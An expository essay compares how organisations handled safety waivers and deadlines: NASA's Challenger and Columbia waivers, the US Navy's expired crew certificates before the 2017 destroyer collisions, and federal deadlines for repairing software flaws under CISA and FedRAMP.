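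Thiokol's engineers also had a practical reason to close the entry. They were reporting the same fault to the monthly meeting, the readiness reviews and a special task force. McDonald wanted more people solving the problem and fewer tracking it, and said the monthly list had grown so thick that nobody would read it. Even Boisjoly, who argued against launching Challenger, described the closure as bookkeeping. But Russell testified that he had not known the entry carried a constraint, or that closing it could remove one. Marshall's quality staff also used the monthly list, which looked like a duplicate, to check the readiness reviews.

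On 24 December, Wear complained to Thiokol that its closure record was "very poor". Marshall had opened 11 problems in the previous six months, and only one had closed. Wear later told the commission that the letter was meant to speed up the repairs, but counting closures was a poor way to ask for that.

Mulloy and Wear testified that they had decided to reject McDonald's request, but Wear never answered the letter. The staff who ran the tracker noted on 18 December that they had received the contractor's closure, and on 23 January 1986 they entered "problem is considered closed". Both managers called this an error because neither had signed it. Nobody had corrected the entry by the hearing on 2 May.

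The error removed the last check. At each readiness review at Marshall, a quality representative would normally name the problems still open in the tracker, and the project then had to deal with them. Wear said that the project got no such prompt for Challenger because the tracker showed the problem as closed. The entry of 23 January came too late to have caused this, since even the headquarters review had taken place on 15 January. The more likely cause is the entry of 18 December, a date on which the tracker also shows the constraint as closed. That entry noted that a request had arrived, but it seems to have had the same effect as granting the request.

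Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the constraint was still in force and that he had, in effect, waived it for Challenger, but the tracker had no record of this. The commission found that the tracking system had failed by allowing flights to continue despite persistent damage, and had failed again in the "strange sequence" of six waivers followed by a flight with no record of a waiver or even of a constraint. It also criticised following up only damage that went beyond past experience, which let major problems drop out of the system as they became familiar.

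The mistaken entry probably did not change Marshall's decision. Mulloy said he would have acted the same way if the constraint had still been listed. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who approved the launch the night before, after engineers had objected to the cold, did not think knowing of a formal waiver would have mattered either. A constraint that nobody could waive would have mattered, even though it was on the other joint, because both joints were on the same vehicle and neither had a finished repair.

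### Whether the managers knowingly broke the rules

The Rogers Commission treated the waivers largely as a way around safety requirements, writing, for example, that NASA approved the 1983 waiver "to avoid the obligations" of the rule on backups. But Diane Vaughan sees the same waivers as a sign that the managers were following the rules.

The records of the constraint mostly support Vaughan. Staff recorded a technical reason for each of the six waivers and initialled the entries, which people hiding a violation would not usually do. Mulloy openly explained his reading of the word "constraint", and Thiokol's managers described much the same practice. Lindstrom had presented his definition as guidelines to help with decisions. It allowed a flight with an open problem if there was "sufficient rationale", although the rationale had to show that the problem would not occur.

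Marshall's failure to report the constraint to the programme office is harder to defend, because a written rule required it. But the evidence does not establish that anyone knowingly broke that rule. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents and that people disagreed about which ones applied. It also concluded that Moore was misled but not intentionally deceived.

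*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, defends the managers more fully. It accuses the commission of dismissing what Marshall's staff said, and argues that the staff could not have prevented the accident because they had studied the joints and concluded that the joints were not hazardous. This is hard to reconcile with Mulloy's own testimony that the O-ring erosion was "a very serious problem". Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, did not share the staff's confidence either. He thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but admitted that he had told only colleagues and not "the right people".

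### Six renewals without an outside decision

On paper, Marshall had most of what an exception system needs: a central tracker, a block on launch and a new review before every flight. Each waiver covered one flight, so in practice waivers expired every few weeks. But Mulloy could renew them any number of times, and recurring damage did not make the next renewal harder to get. Under a limit like the airlines', which allows one extension before an outsider must agree, the constraint would have reached Aldrich's office by the third flight, in October 1985.

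An outside signature might not have been enough, because headquarters had signed the 1983 waiver and its staff heard the August briefing without stopping the flights. They would have needed to know that they were renewing permission to fly with an unsolved problem.

The two systems also treat a missing record in opposite ways. An aircraft with a fault that affects its airworthiness stays on the ground unless someone can find an entry that permits the flight. At Marshall, a problem held up the review only if it appeared on the list of open items, so a clerical error was enough to let the shuttle pass the review.

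## Shuttle waivers from Challenger to Columbia

Before Challenger, each waiver of the booster constraint covered a single flight. Many of the shuttle's other waivers stayed in force for ten years or more, and by 2003 there were thousands of them. Engineers had justified each one separately, but no NASA office was responsible for judging their combined effect.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat shield on the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The board also examined how NASA handled known faults across the programme, including its waivers.

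### The critical items list

NASA's engineers listed the ways each part of the shuttle could fail and worked out the worst effect on a flight. Parts with dangerous failures went onto the critical items list. According to the final edition of NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight (NASA, 2007), engineers next looked for a design change that would remove or reduce the risk. They then wrote down the inspections, operating procedures and launch rules that would make the failure less likely or less harmful. These formed the "retention rationale", the written case for keeping the part as it was.

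NASA required critical systems to survive one failure. A part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle needed a waiver, even if it had never gone wrong, unless NASA could redesign or replace it. A car's steering column would need a waiver under this rule because it has no backup. A waiver therefore did not always mean that a part was defective. But the 1983 waiver for Challenger's field joint was issued under the same rule, and that joint had a record of damage, so a count of waivers does not show how many covered parts with known problems.

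### What each count includes

The second part of the board's report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), gives the best-known figures. The critical items list had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 were in Criticality 1 or 1R, the most serious categories. Of those, 3,233 had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a review.

Other counts differ widely. Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Florida Today, 2005) gives a total for the whole programme and a separate figure for critical systems. A statement on the website SpaceRef gives a similar total, but NASA's plan starts from a much smaller number.

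| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,233 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | Criticality 1 and 1R items with waivers |
| 1,672 | Kelly | Waivers for flaws that could destroy the shuttle, twice the number at the time of Challenger |
| Nearly 6,000 | Kelly | All waivers of engineering and safety requirements before the clean-up |
| Over 5,000 | SpaceRef | All active waivers before the clean-up |
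| 650 | NASA | The "original set" in a review of waivers of the programme's requirements |

The newspaper's 1,672 probably covers only Criticality 1, while the board also included 1R, the parts with a backup. Half of 1,672 is 836, roughly in line with the 700 or more parts that Vaughan found in the boosters' category before Challenger. The two largest totals cover departures from requirements of every kind, including those with minor consequences. The 650 is the hardest to interpret, but it probably leaves out most of the waivers on critical items, because NASA reviewed the critical items list separately.

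The board took the growing numbers of critical items and waivers as a sign of substantially greater risk. The counts are weak evidence of that, because many of the waivers turned out to concern parts that no longer flew. The evidence better supports the conclusion that NASA had lost track of which waivers still mattered.

### Why nobody saw the waivers together

The analysis behind the critical items list started with individual parts and worked upwards. Boeing did the hazard analysis under contract, and by 2001 the programme required it to study only the subsystems, no longer the shuttle as a whole. Engineers could show that each waiver was tolerable without anyone asking whether two of the waived parts depended on each other. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that only the most expert users could use the waiver section of the programme's database.

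Managers also had very little time for each waiver. A top-level launch review usually lasted four hours, which would allow less than five seconds for each of the 3,233 waivers. Managers had to trust justifications that other people had written, often years earlier. A 1988 review, which the board quotes, had criticised those justifications as biased towards proving the design safe, "sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary". It also found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver.

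Another team investigated the programme after an engine malfunction nearly caused a disaster during a Columbia launch in 1999. It concluded that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who decided whether to launch. Kelly adds that NASA had purged its waivers once before, after Challenger, and that most of those in force in 2003 dated from that purge.

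A member of the board told Time (2003) that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some, but that others were "things you've learned to live with". With thousands of waivers on the list, managers could not tell the two kinds apart.

### Foam as an anomaly and an accepted risk

The shuttle's requirements barred the external tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, yet foam came off on most flights. NASA dealt with the foam loss mainly through in-flight anomalies and hazard reports, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not trace the foam strike to a waiver. If managers declared an in-flight anomaly, a named office had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. A hazard report recorded a danger and the reasons for flying with it.

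In June 1992 the tank lost a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over a fitting that joined the shuttle to the tank. Two offices opened anomalies and closed them for incompatible reasons. The integration office called the damage to the heat shield an "accepted flight risk" and wrote it up in Hazard Report 37, while the tank project decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA's definition required an accepted risk to arise from circumstances unlikely to recur. The same ramp shed foam again four months later and in 1994, but nobody noticed either loss until the board had NASA search its old pictures.

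Foam came off again in October 2002 and dented a ring on one of the boosters. Instead of declaring an anomaly, managers assigned an "action", a lower category that did not have to be complete before the next launch. They set its deadline after the next flight, then moved it until after Columbia's. In effect, they deferred the issue and then extended the deferral, and neither deadline could stop a launch. At the review before the next flight, managers restated the old assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged Hazard Report 37. After the foam strike on Columbia was discovered, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing its last mission, looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

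The heat shield is the closest link between the accident and the critical items list. The board noted that it was on the list, but NASA names it among the systems that had previously been exempt from the failure analysis. If both are right, the heat shield was listed without the analysis that normally supported an entry. More generally, the board linked the accident to managers' authority, because those responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements and the waivers to them.

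### An authority outside the programme

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. The authority would also be responsible for the failure analyses, study hazards across the whole shuttle, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to classify anomalies is the most relevant to the foam, because under it programme managers could not have downgraded the October 2002 loss on their own.

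When a programme manager who must meet a launch date and a budget also decides how strong a part must be, the easiest response to a weak part is to lower the requirement. The third part of the board's report, *A Look Ahead* (2003), gives an example from shortly before Columbia's last launch. Tests had shown that several of the rings attaching the boosters to the tank were too weak. The rings were supposed to withstand 1.4 times the highest load expected in flight. To accommodate the launch schedule, the chair of a meeting on the tank cut this to 1.25 after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review. A ring that could bear 1.3 times the load would have failed the old requirement but met the new one without a waiver. The rings did not cause the accident, but the change shows how a manager can accept more risk without adding to the number of waivers.

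The board's models included SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. Its managers cannot adjust a safety requirement without approval from both the requirement's owner and a separate body that checks compliance. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. This suggests that independent verification helps, but not by how much, since the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and customers.

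A safety office needs more than formal independence. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but each space centre kept its own safety staff. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, so he had to assess his own work independently. The programme also paid for much of the safety staff's support. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that safety staff in meetings nearly always faced people with more information and more capacity for analysis.

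NASA launched its technical authority in January 2005 under its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, as Morring (2005) reported in *Aviation Week*. Geveden told SpaceNews that before the accident the shuttle office had owned the requirements "but also evaluated itself on them". In its assessment on SpaceRef, the task group that oversaw the return to flight considered the authority a real check on waivers because it had no budget or schedule to protect. Several members were less satisfied with NASA's management in general, and wrote in observations also carried by SpaceRef that "many fundamental concerns persist".

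NASA did not fully adopt the board's design. Under its return-to-flight plan, the programme manager still approved waivers, with the technical authority's concurrence. That concurrence could become a formality, added after the programme has already made its decision, even though requiring two approvals is nominally stricter than requiring one.

### What the clean-up removed

In June 2003, each part of the shuttle programme presented a plan for reviewing its waivers, and the work finished two years later. Reviewers had to check the engineering case for each waiver and look for risk that had gradually increased over the years. To guard against the kind of drift seen with the O-rings, any departure from the original design that kept recurring or grew worse needed a new justification. Where a requirement had several well-founded waivers, reviewers could propose changing the requirement.

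By June 2005, Kelly reported, the total had fallen from nearly 6,000 to about 500. If those figures are right, NASA kept only about one waiver in twelve. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said the shorter list "keeps management attention focused on our real problems". That is plausible, but he was predicting the effect before the shuttle had flown again. A four-hour review of 500 waivers would still allow only 29 seconds for each, so managers would need to know which were the most dangerous. Kelly had no figure for how many of the 500 concerned the most critical systems.

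Most of the cut seems to have been paperwork. Reviewers removed waivers for parts that no longer flew, procedures that no longer applied and problems that NASA had recorded twice. About half of the 650 waivers in NASA's account concerned electromagnetic interference, and most of those were obsolete. Other waivers covered faults that engineers had already fixed by redesigning the equipment before the review. Neither Kelly nor NASA says how many waivers ended because somebody fixed a fault during the review. The article's opening claim that the shuttles would fly with 90% fewer known problems is therefore too strong, because deleting the waiver for a discarded part does not make a shuttle safer.

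If only 500 waivers of any kind remained, NASA must have ended at least 2,700 of the 3,233 waivers on critical items that the board had counted. That is hard to reconcile with NASA's plan, which describes a selective check of the critical items list, based on the accident investigation and a sample of the most critical entries. Duplication may explain part of the difference. The retention rationale already recorded why NASA accepted a part, and the statement on SpaceRef mentions removing waivers that duplicated "other risk acceptance paperwork". Removing such a waiver would still leave the part without a backup. The totals may also rest on different definitions of a waiver.

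NASA did make many repairs in the same period, and it tested more than 116 hardware changes on the first two flights after the accident. The first flight, in July 2005, still lost large pieces of foam, so NASA removed another foam ramp from the tank before the second. Since NASA had treated foam loss as an anomaly, this work may not have changed the number of waivers. The Return to Flight Task Group warned that some of the equipment under development might not meet every requirement and would then need additional waivers.

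### Later rules on waivers

Whether the list of waivers grows back after a purge depends on who can grant new ones and what makes them end. NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), a training presentation, explains that the project rules issued that March recognised only changes to a requirement and waivers of it. In August 2010, NASA adopted a mandatory standard for requesting relief from its agency-wide safety requirements (NASA, 2010). The standard placed these requests under the technical authority of the headquarters safety office, so a project could not decide on them alone. NASA may since have changed who approves a waiver, how long it lasts and how often someone must review it.

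An independent signature does not by itself prevent neglect. At least 1,160 waivers had gone through an approval process but had not been reviewed in ten years. If each of the 3,233 waivers on critical items had expired after four years unless renewed, NASA would have faced about 800 reviews a year, or 15 a week. It would have had to find engineers for that work or give up the waivers it no longer needed.

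## US Navy ships sailing on expired certificates

Many of the shuttle's waivers went ten years without a review because nothing required them to end. The US Navy set and tracked expiry dates for the certificates that show a warship's crew can do its work, but its ships in Japan kept sailing after those dates had passed. By June 2017, 37% of the certificates for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based there had expired. Two of those destroyers collided with merchant ships that summer, killing 17 sailors.

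### How a crew earns a certificate

Each certificate covers one area of competence, such as navigation, seamanship or air warfare, and a destroyer needs about 22 of them. The Afloat Training Group, which trains and tests crews for the surface fleet, takes a crew through four stages in each area. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the group checks that the equipment works, reviews the core skills, gives the crew hands-on training, and then holds a formal test. The seamanship certificate requires the crew to recover a person from the water and moor to a buoy, among other tasks, and the navigation certificate requires it to anchor at a precise spot.

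A ship based in the United States follows a 36-month cycle of maintenance, training and deployment. Its certificates expire when it enters major maintenance, and the crew earns them again before the next deployment. Ships based in Japan had a 24-month cycle. The Navy treated them as ready for orders whenever they were out of major maintenance, so crews had to fit training and tests between operations. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the planned schedules. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States had 26% of their time set aside for training, while those based in Japan had none.

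Navy leaders had believed that constant operations would keep the crews sharp. Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second-in-command, told a House hearing that for many years he had made "the wrong assumption" that the ships in Japan had the most proficient crews (Federal News Network, 2017).

### How the lapses spread

In January 2015, only 7% of the certificates had expired, so the share rose more than fivefold in about two and a half years. By June 2017, over two-thirds of the expired certificates had been out of date for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had lapses in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

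If a certificate is valid for 24 months and the crew renews it x months late, it is out of date for x/(24 + x) of the time. A share of 7% corresponds to a delay of just under two months, which could mean little more than a late test. A share of 37% corresponds to a delay of about 14 months, which is more than half of the next cycle. The 14-month figure is only a rough guide because the real share was still rising.

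Crews had less and less time to train. The average cruiser or destroyer in the region spent 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, and repairs at the Yokosuka shipyard took longer. The training groups were also short of testers. The Navy had raised their posts from 120 to 180, but 30 to 40 were unfilled.

GAO had warned about this in 2015 and recommended a schedule that crews could sustain. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had drawn up new schedules, but the Navy had no binding deadline to adopt them. When Pendleton's team asked again in August 2017, the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and no ship was using them.

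### Plans in place of certificates

If a crew could not quickly renew a certificate, the ship's captain wrote a risk assessment and mitigation plan. It had to state what prevented the renewal, what risks this created, what compensating measures the ship would take (such as extra supervision or experienced sailors on loan), and when the crew would complete the certification. Headquarters then decided how to use the ship. The Navy meant such cases to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certificate and a plan for it.

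The Navy's reviewers found that almost all the plans they examined from Yokosuka listed a lack of training time as the cause and a new training date as the remedy. A new date does not reduce the risk in the meantime, so these plans deferred the training without a real compensating measure. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, later told Congress that the process had begun as risk mitigation and "devolved into almost a rubber stamp". He used Vaughan's term for it, "normalization of deviance", in the same testimony, which Federal News Network covered in *Navy says it’s closed training, certification gaps in accident-prone 7th Fleet* (2018).

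The Navy gave two accounts of who approved the plans. In written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020), the record of a September 2017 hearing, it named the ship's immediate superior or the commander of surface forces in the Pacific. But officials had told the House that the commander of the 7th Fleet, which operates the ships in the western Pacific, had to approve them. The two accounts may refer to different decisions, since the fleet commander assigned the missions and could send a ship to sea regardless of who had signed its plan.

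The Navy did not tell the Senate how many plans it had approved. If each of the 11 ships needed 22 certificates and 37% had expired, about 90 certificates would have expired, though one plan may have covered several. Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017) reports that the fleet had used the plans routinely and increasingly for two years, yet several retired senior officials had never heard of them. Moran said requests were increasing "at an alarming rate".

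In its answers to senators, the Navy insisted that the plans were not waivers. A certificate was either current or expired, and the plan only recorded when the crew would renew it. This at least kept the lapses visible. If the Navy had extended the expiry dates instead, GAO might have found nearly all the fleet's certificates current.

No rule kept these ships in port with expired certificates, whereas an airliner with an overdue repair is not allowed to fly. The 7th Fleet commander, who received reports on the certificates, also had missions to fill. Richardson testified that the fall in certification "should have been brought to our attention more urgently".

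He also partly defended the practice, saying that a crew with an expired certificate, like a driver with an expired licence, may still have the skill, and that the Navy can keep a ship with one lapse in an advanced area away from that kind of mission. This argument is reasonable for a short delay but much less convincing after a year, when many of the sailors who passed the test may have left the ship. Richardson said that lapses became a great concern when they covered many areas, especially the basic skills needed to operate safely.

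### What the lapses had to do with the collisions

USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June 2017, and seven of its sailors died. Ten more died on 21 August, when USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. Early reports disagreed about the two ships' certificates. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) reports that GAO found Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certificates and McCain lacked six of ten, and that the Navy objected to the findings. Federal News Network later put the numbers at 15 of 22 for Fitzgerald and seven for McCain.

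The Navy's written answers to the Senate largely explain the difference. They divide the certificates into two tiers, which seem to correspond to basic skills and more advanced warfighting. The table shows their status on 1 August 2017 and includes USS Antietam, a cruiser that had run aground in Tokyo Bay in January.

| Ship | Tier 1 certificates held | Tier 2 certificates held | Total missing |
|---|---|---|---|
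| Fitzgerald | 7 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 15 |
| John S. McCain | 11 of 12 | 4 of 10 | 7 |
| Antietam | 7 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 13 |

GAO's figures match the second tier exactly, although its list reportedly included seamanship, which sounds like a basic skill.

All three ships had current navigation certificates, which meant their crews had passed the navigation test. The same was true of USS Lake Champlain, a US-based cruiser that had collided with a fishing boat in May. However, all four ships' surface warfare certificates had been expired for between nine and 17 months. The more advanced exercises for that certificate require the bridge crew to work with the combat information centre, where sailors track other vessels by radar. The Navy's reviewers thought that a current surface warfare certificate could have helped to make up for weaknesses in the basic tests.

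This is the closest link between a lapse and a collision, because the two teams on Fitzgerald did not work together. The sailors in the information centre were inattentive and unaware of several nearby ships, including the one that hit them. The officers on the bridge did not use all available means to work out how close the other ships would pass.

But a test might not have exposed the problem. The navigation test did not cover how to track and avoid other vessels, and a bridge team could pass without working well with the information centre. When assessors tested Fitzgerald's crew in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations in most exercises but left this out of their summary. Four months later, the ship still had its navigation certificate. The surface warfare exercises did not explicitly grade teamwork between the bridge and the information centre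 either.

The lapses seem less relevant to the McCain collision. The sailors steering the ship accidentally moved control from one console to another and then slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which turned the ship into the tanker's path. The reviewers attributed this partly to sailors not knowing the console well. Three members of the bridge team were on loan from Antietam, and the records listed two of them as qualified from the day they reported aboard, although they had taken no new test. Their current papers were therefore weak evidence that they could do the job on that ship.

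Ships with and without lapses are also hard to compare, because nearly every ship in Japan had at least one. Overwork may have caused both the lapses and the mistakes. One internal Navy study put the average sailor's time on duty at 108 hours a week, compared with the Navy's standard of 81. The reviewers claimed more broadly that decisions at headquarters had let risk build up unnoticed in all four cases until the ships were not ready to operate safely. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports blaming any one expired certificate.

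### Reforms after the collisions

In September 2017, the Navy announced that only the commander of the Pacific Fleet, a four-star admiral, could approve a plan. It cancelled all existing plans the following month. Inspectors began checking the crew and equipment of every ship in Japan, and a ship that failed could not receive a mission until the problems were fixed. The Navy set up a separate group to train and certify these ships, with a dedicated training period after each maintenance period. According to the U.S. Navy's *Special Report Surface Force Readiness Reforms*, it created a command for their readiness in April 2018.

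Under the new rules, a ship could take on only missions for which its crew held current certificates. This limited the missions the 7th Fleet could carry out. When the Navy answered the senators' questions, the fleet had four ships that were not in maintenance. One was unavailable while its crew trained, another could perform only one kind of mission, and the other two had most of their certificates. The Pacific Fleet had approved no exceptions.

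In 2018, Richardson told Congress that no ship in the Japan-based fleet was operating without the certificates its missions required. Ships could still have lacked certificates for missions they did not perform. The assurance came from the Navy, not from GAO, whose auditors had uncovered the rise in lapses.

Approval moved to a higher rank but was still not independent, because the commander of the Pacific Fleet was responsible both for preparing ships and for supplying them for operations. The Navy wanted a single headquarters to oversee training and certification worldwide, but a provision in the annual defence spending laws kept those functions under the Pacific Fleet in its own region. Some members of Congress wanted to keep this arrangement, arguing that the region's size and heavy traffic made it different from others.

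The Navy also reconsidered how many inspections it needed. Its reviewers had found that a ship could face as many as 238 inspections, certifications and assistance visits in 36 months, or about three every two weeks. Richardson said many inspectors never spoke to the captain. Fewer, more thorough tests might leave crews more time to train and give captains a clearer picture of their weaknesses.

Captains also had to feel able to report that a ship was unfit. Richardson told the Senate that he would give a medal to a commander who did so. But ProPublica reported a dispute over remarks in San Diego by Admiral Philip Davidson, who had led the Navy's review. Davidson said through a spokesman that his words might have been misinterpreted. He said he had meant that the Navy would replace unfit ships with others, and that nobody would lose their job for responsibly raising a safety concern.

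In 2017, the Navy required a four-star fleet commander to approve sailing on an expired certificate. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019) describes a milder rule, under which anyone who operates a ship outside the surface force's guidance must notify a four-star fleet commander. The two rules may cover different cases, but a commander who only has to be notified can let an exception go ahead by doing nothing.

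## Security exceptions and repair deadlines in information security

The Navy's certificates had expiry dates, but nothing kept a ship with expired certificates in port. Civilian US agencies face a similar problem, because they run computer systems with known flaws that they have promised to repair. An agency records these promises in a plan of action and milestones, which lists a system's known weaknesses and a repair date for each. It also has to meet deadlines set by others, because an attacker may exploit a flaw before the agency fixes it. Those deadlines became much shorter in 2026, as AI made it faster to find flaws and turn them into attacks.

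### Plans, exceptions and accepted risks

Before a federal system goes into service, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether the agency can accept the risk from the system's remaining weaknesses. The official accepts that risk in their own name and may not delegate the decision. The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses that the agency intends to repair.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the plan's format in 2001. Each entry gives the weakness, the office responsible, the resources needed, the milestones and a completion date. Agencies have to keep the original date and record any delay in a separate column. A reviewer can then see that a repair now due in March has already slipped three times, and is less likely to judge the next extension only against the last one.

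Suppose an agency's payroll server runs an operating system that its manufacturer no longer supports, and a replacement will take nine months. The agency can defer the repair by entering the replacement in its plan with a date nine months away. It may also need an exception to its own rule against unsupported software. A careful security chief would make that exception expire when the new server is due and require compensating measures until then, such as disconnecting the old server from the internet and checking its logs every day. If the new server is late, somebody has to ask for an extension or switch the old one off. The authorising official could instead accept the risk, which means the agency no longer promises a repair. That decision has no built-in end date and may last until somebody reviews it.

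Customers bear much of the risk from flaws in a cloud provider's service. Under the 2026 rules of FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, the provider tracks and reports the flaws, and each agency keeps a plan for those that affect its own security decisions. InfusionPoints (2026), a consultancy, explains that the agency's plan is not meant to be a "catch-all spreadsheet" of the provider's weaknesses. This gives each list a clear owner, but an agency that ignores its providers' reports will have a plan that omits much of its exposure.

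### From severity ratings to evidence of attacks

For years FedRAMP set its deadlines by severity, giving providers 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. Providers typically sent in scan results once a month. Litoborski (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x Just Closed the Cadence Gap. CSPs Have Months, Not Years*, criticises this routine as far slower than the automated tools that detect threats. A high-risk flaw that appeared just after one scan could be two months old before its 30 days ran out.

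The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue binding orders to civilian agencies, took a similar approach in 2019. Its directive 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-risk ones on systems reachable from the internet. But severity measures how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone is using it. In 2021, CISA used directive 22-01 to start a catalogue of flaws that attackers had already exploited. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a new entry, or six months if the flaw dated from before 2021. They had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

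On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both directives with a new one, 26-04, as Smith reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026). CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as a reason for urgency, since it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. An agency now has to answer four questions about each flaw:

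- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to five cases.

| What is true of the flaw | Time to repair it |
|---|---|
| Any three or all four: exposed, catalogued, automatable, total control | 3 days |
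| Catalogued, with at most one of the others | 14 days |
| Not catalogued, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Exposed only, automatable only, or automatable with total control | 60 days |
| None of the four, or total control only | Next major upgrade |

For example, a flaw might let a fully automated attack take total control of a public web server, although nobody has yet used it. Three of the four conditions hold, so the agency has three days to fix it. If staff take the server off the public internet as a compensating measure, only two conditions remain and the limit becomes 60 days. If attackers then exploit the flaw elsewhere and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the limit returns to three days, and the agency must also check whether anyone has broken in.

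Agencies must meet these limits from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days in October. Attackers had begun to exploit critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026), published on a Tuesday, reported that agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches. When CISA issued the order, no one knew how many attacks had succeeded, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026).

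Some less urgent flaws now have no fixed repair date. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency must fix these when the system next receives a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. If the upgrade is delayed by a year, the repair is too, and nobody has to approve an extension. CISA chose this approach to free staff for urgent repairs.

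### FedRAMP's new timetable

FedRAMP had planned to make its own new rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the start to 7 December 2026. A provider that is not ready may keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will report to every agency. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Losing certification is a much stronger consequence than directive 22-01 had, because the company stands to lose government customers.

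Under the new rules, a provider rates each flaw by the harm an attack could do to the agencies using the service. It also judges whether an attack is likely to work and whether attackers could reach the flaw from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets limits for four classes of certification. The table compares class B with class D, which has the shortest limits.

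| Possible harm | Class B, exploitable from the internet | Class B, not likely exploitable | Class D, exploitable from the internet | Class D, not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 4 days | 32 days | 12 hours | 8 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 8 days | 64 days | 2 days | 32 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 192 days | 8 days | 64 days |
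| N2: narrow effects | 96 days | 192 days | 24 days | 192 days |

The provider only has to bring the flaw down to a lower rating within these times, not eliminate it. A class D provider has 12 hours to get an N5 flaw down to N4 or below, perhaps by blocking the traffic that triggers it. If the clock restarts at each new rating, the provider could take 12 hours, then 2, 8 and 24 days, or 34.5 days in all, to get below N2. If the clock runs from the first evaluation, the limit is 24 days. Either way, a quick partial fix gives the provider more time to finish the repair, whereas a single 30-day deadline stays the same even if the flaw is contained on the first day.

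FedRAMP also says only that providers "should" meet these limits, and a company that misses one would not necessarily lose its certification. The time allowed is counted only from when the provider has evaluated the flaw, which should take no more than two days in class D and seven in class B.

The firmest deadline is for classifying unrepaired flaws. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider to classify a flaw as "accepted" if the provider has not fixed or fully mitigated it within 192 days of evaluation, or does not intend to. This prevents a provider from describing a repair as in progress for years.

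### Google Project Zero's disclosure deadline

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, reports each flaw privately to the product's maker and publishes the details when a fixed period ends. It has no legal authority over the maker. Unlike the shuttle's booster manager, however, the maker cannot renew its own permission to leave the flaw unrepaired.

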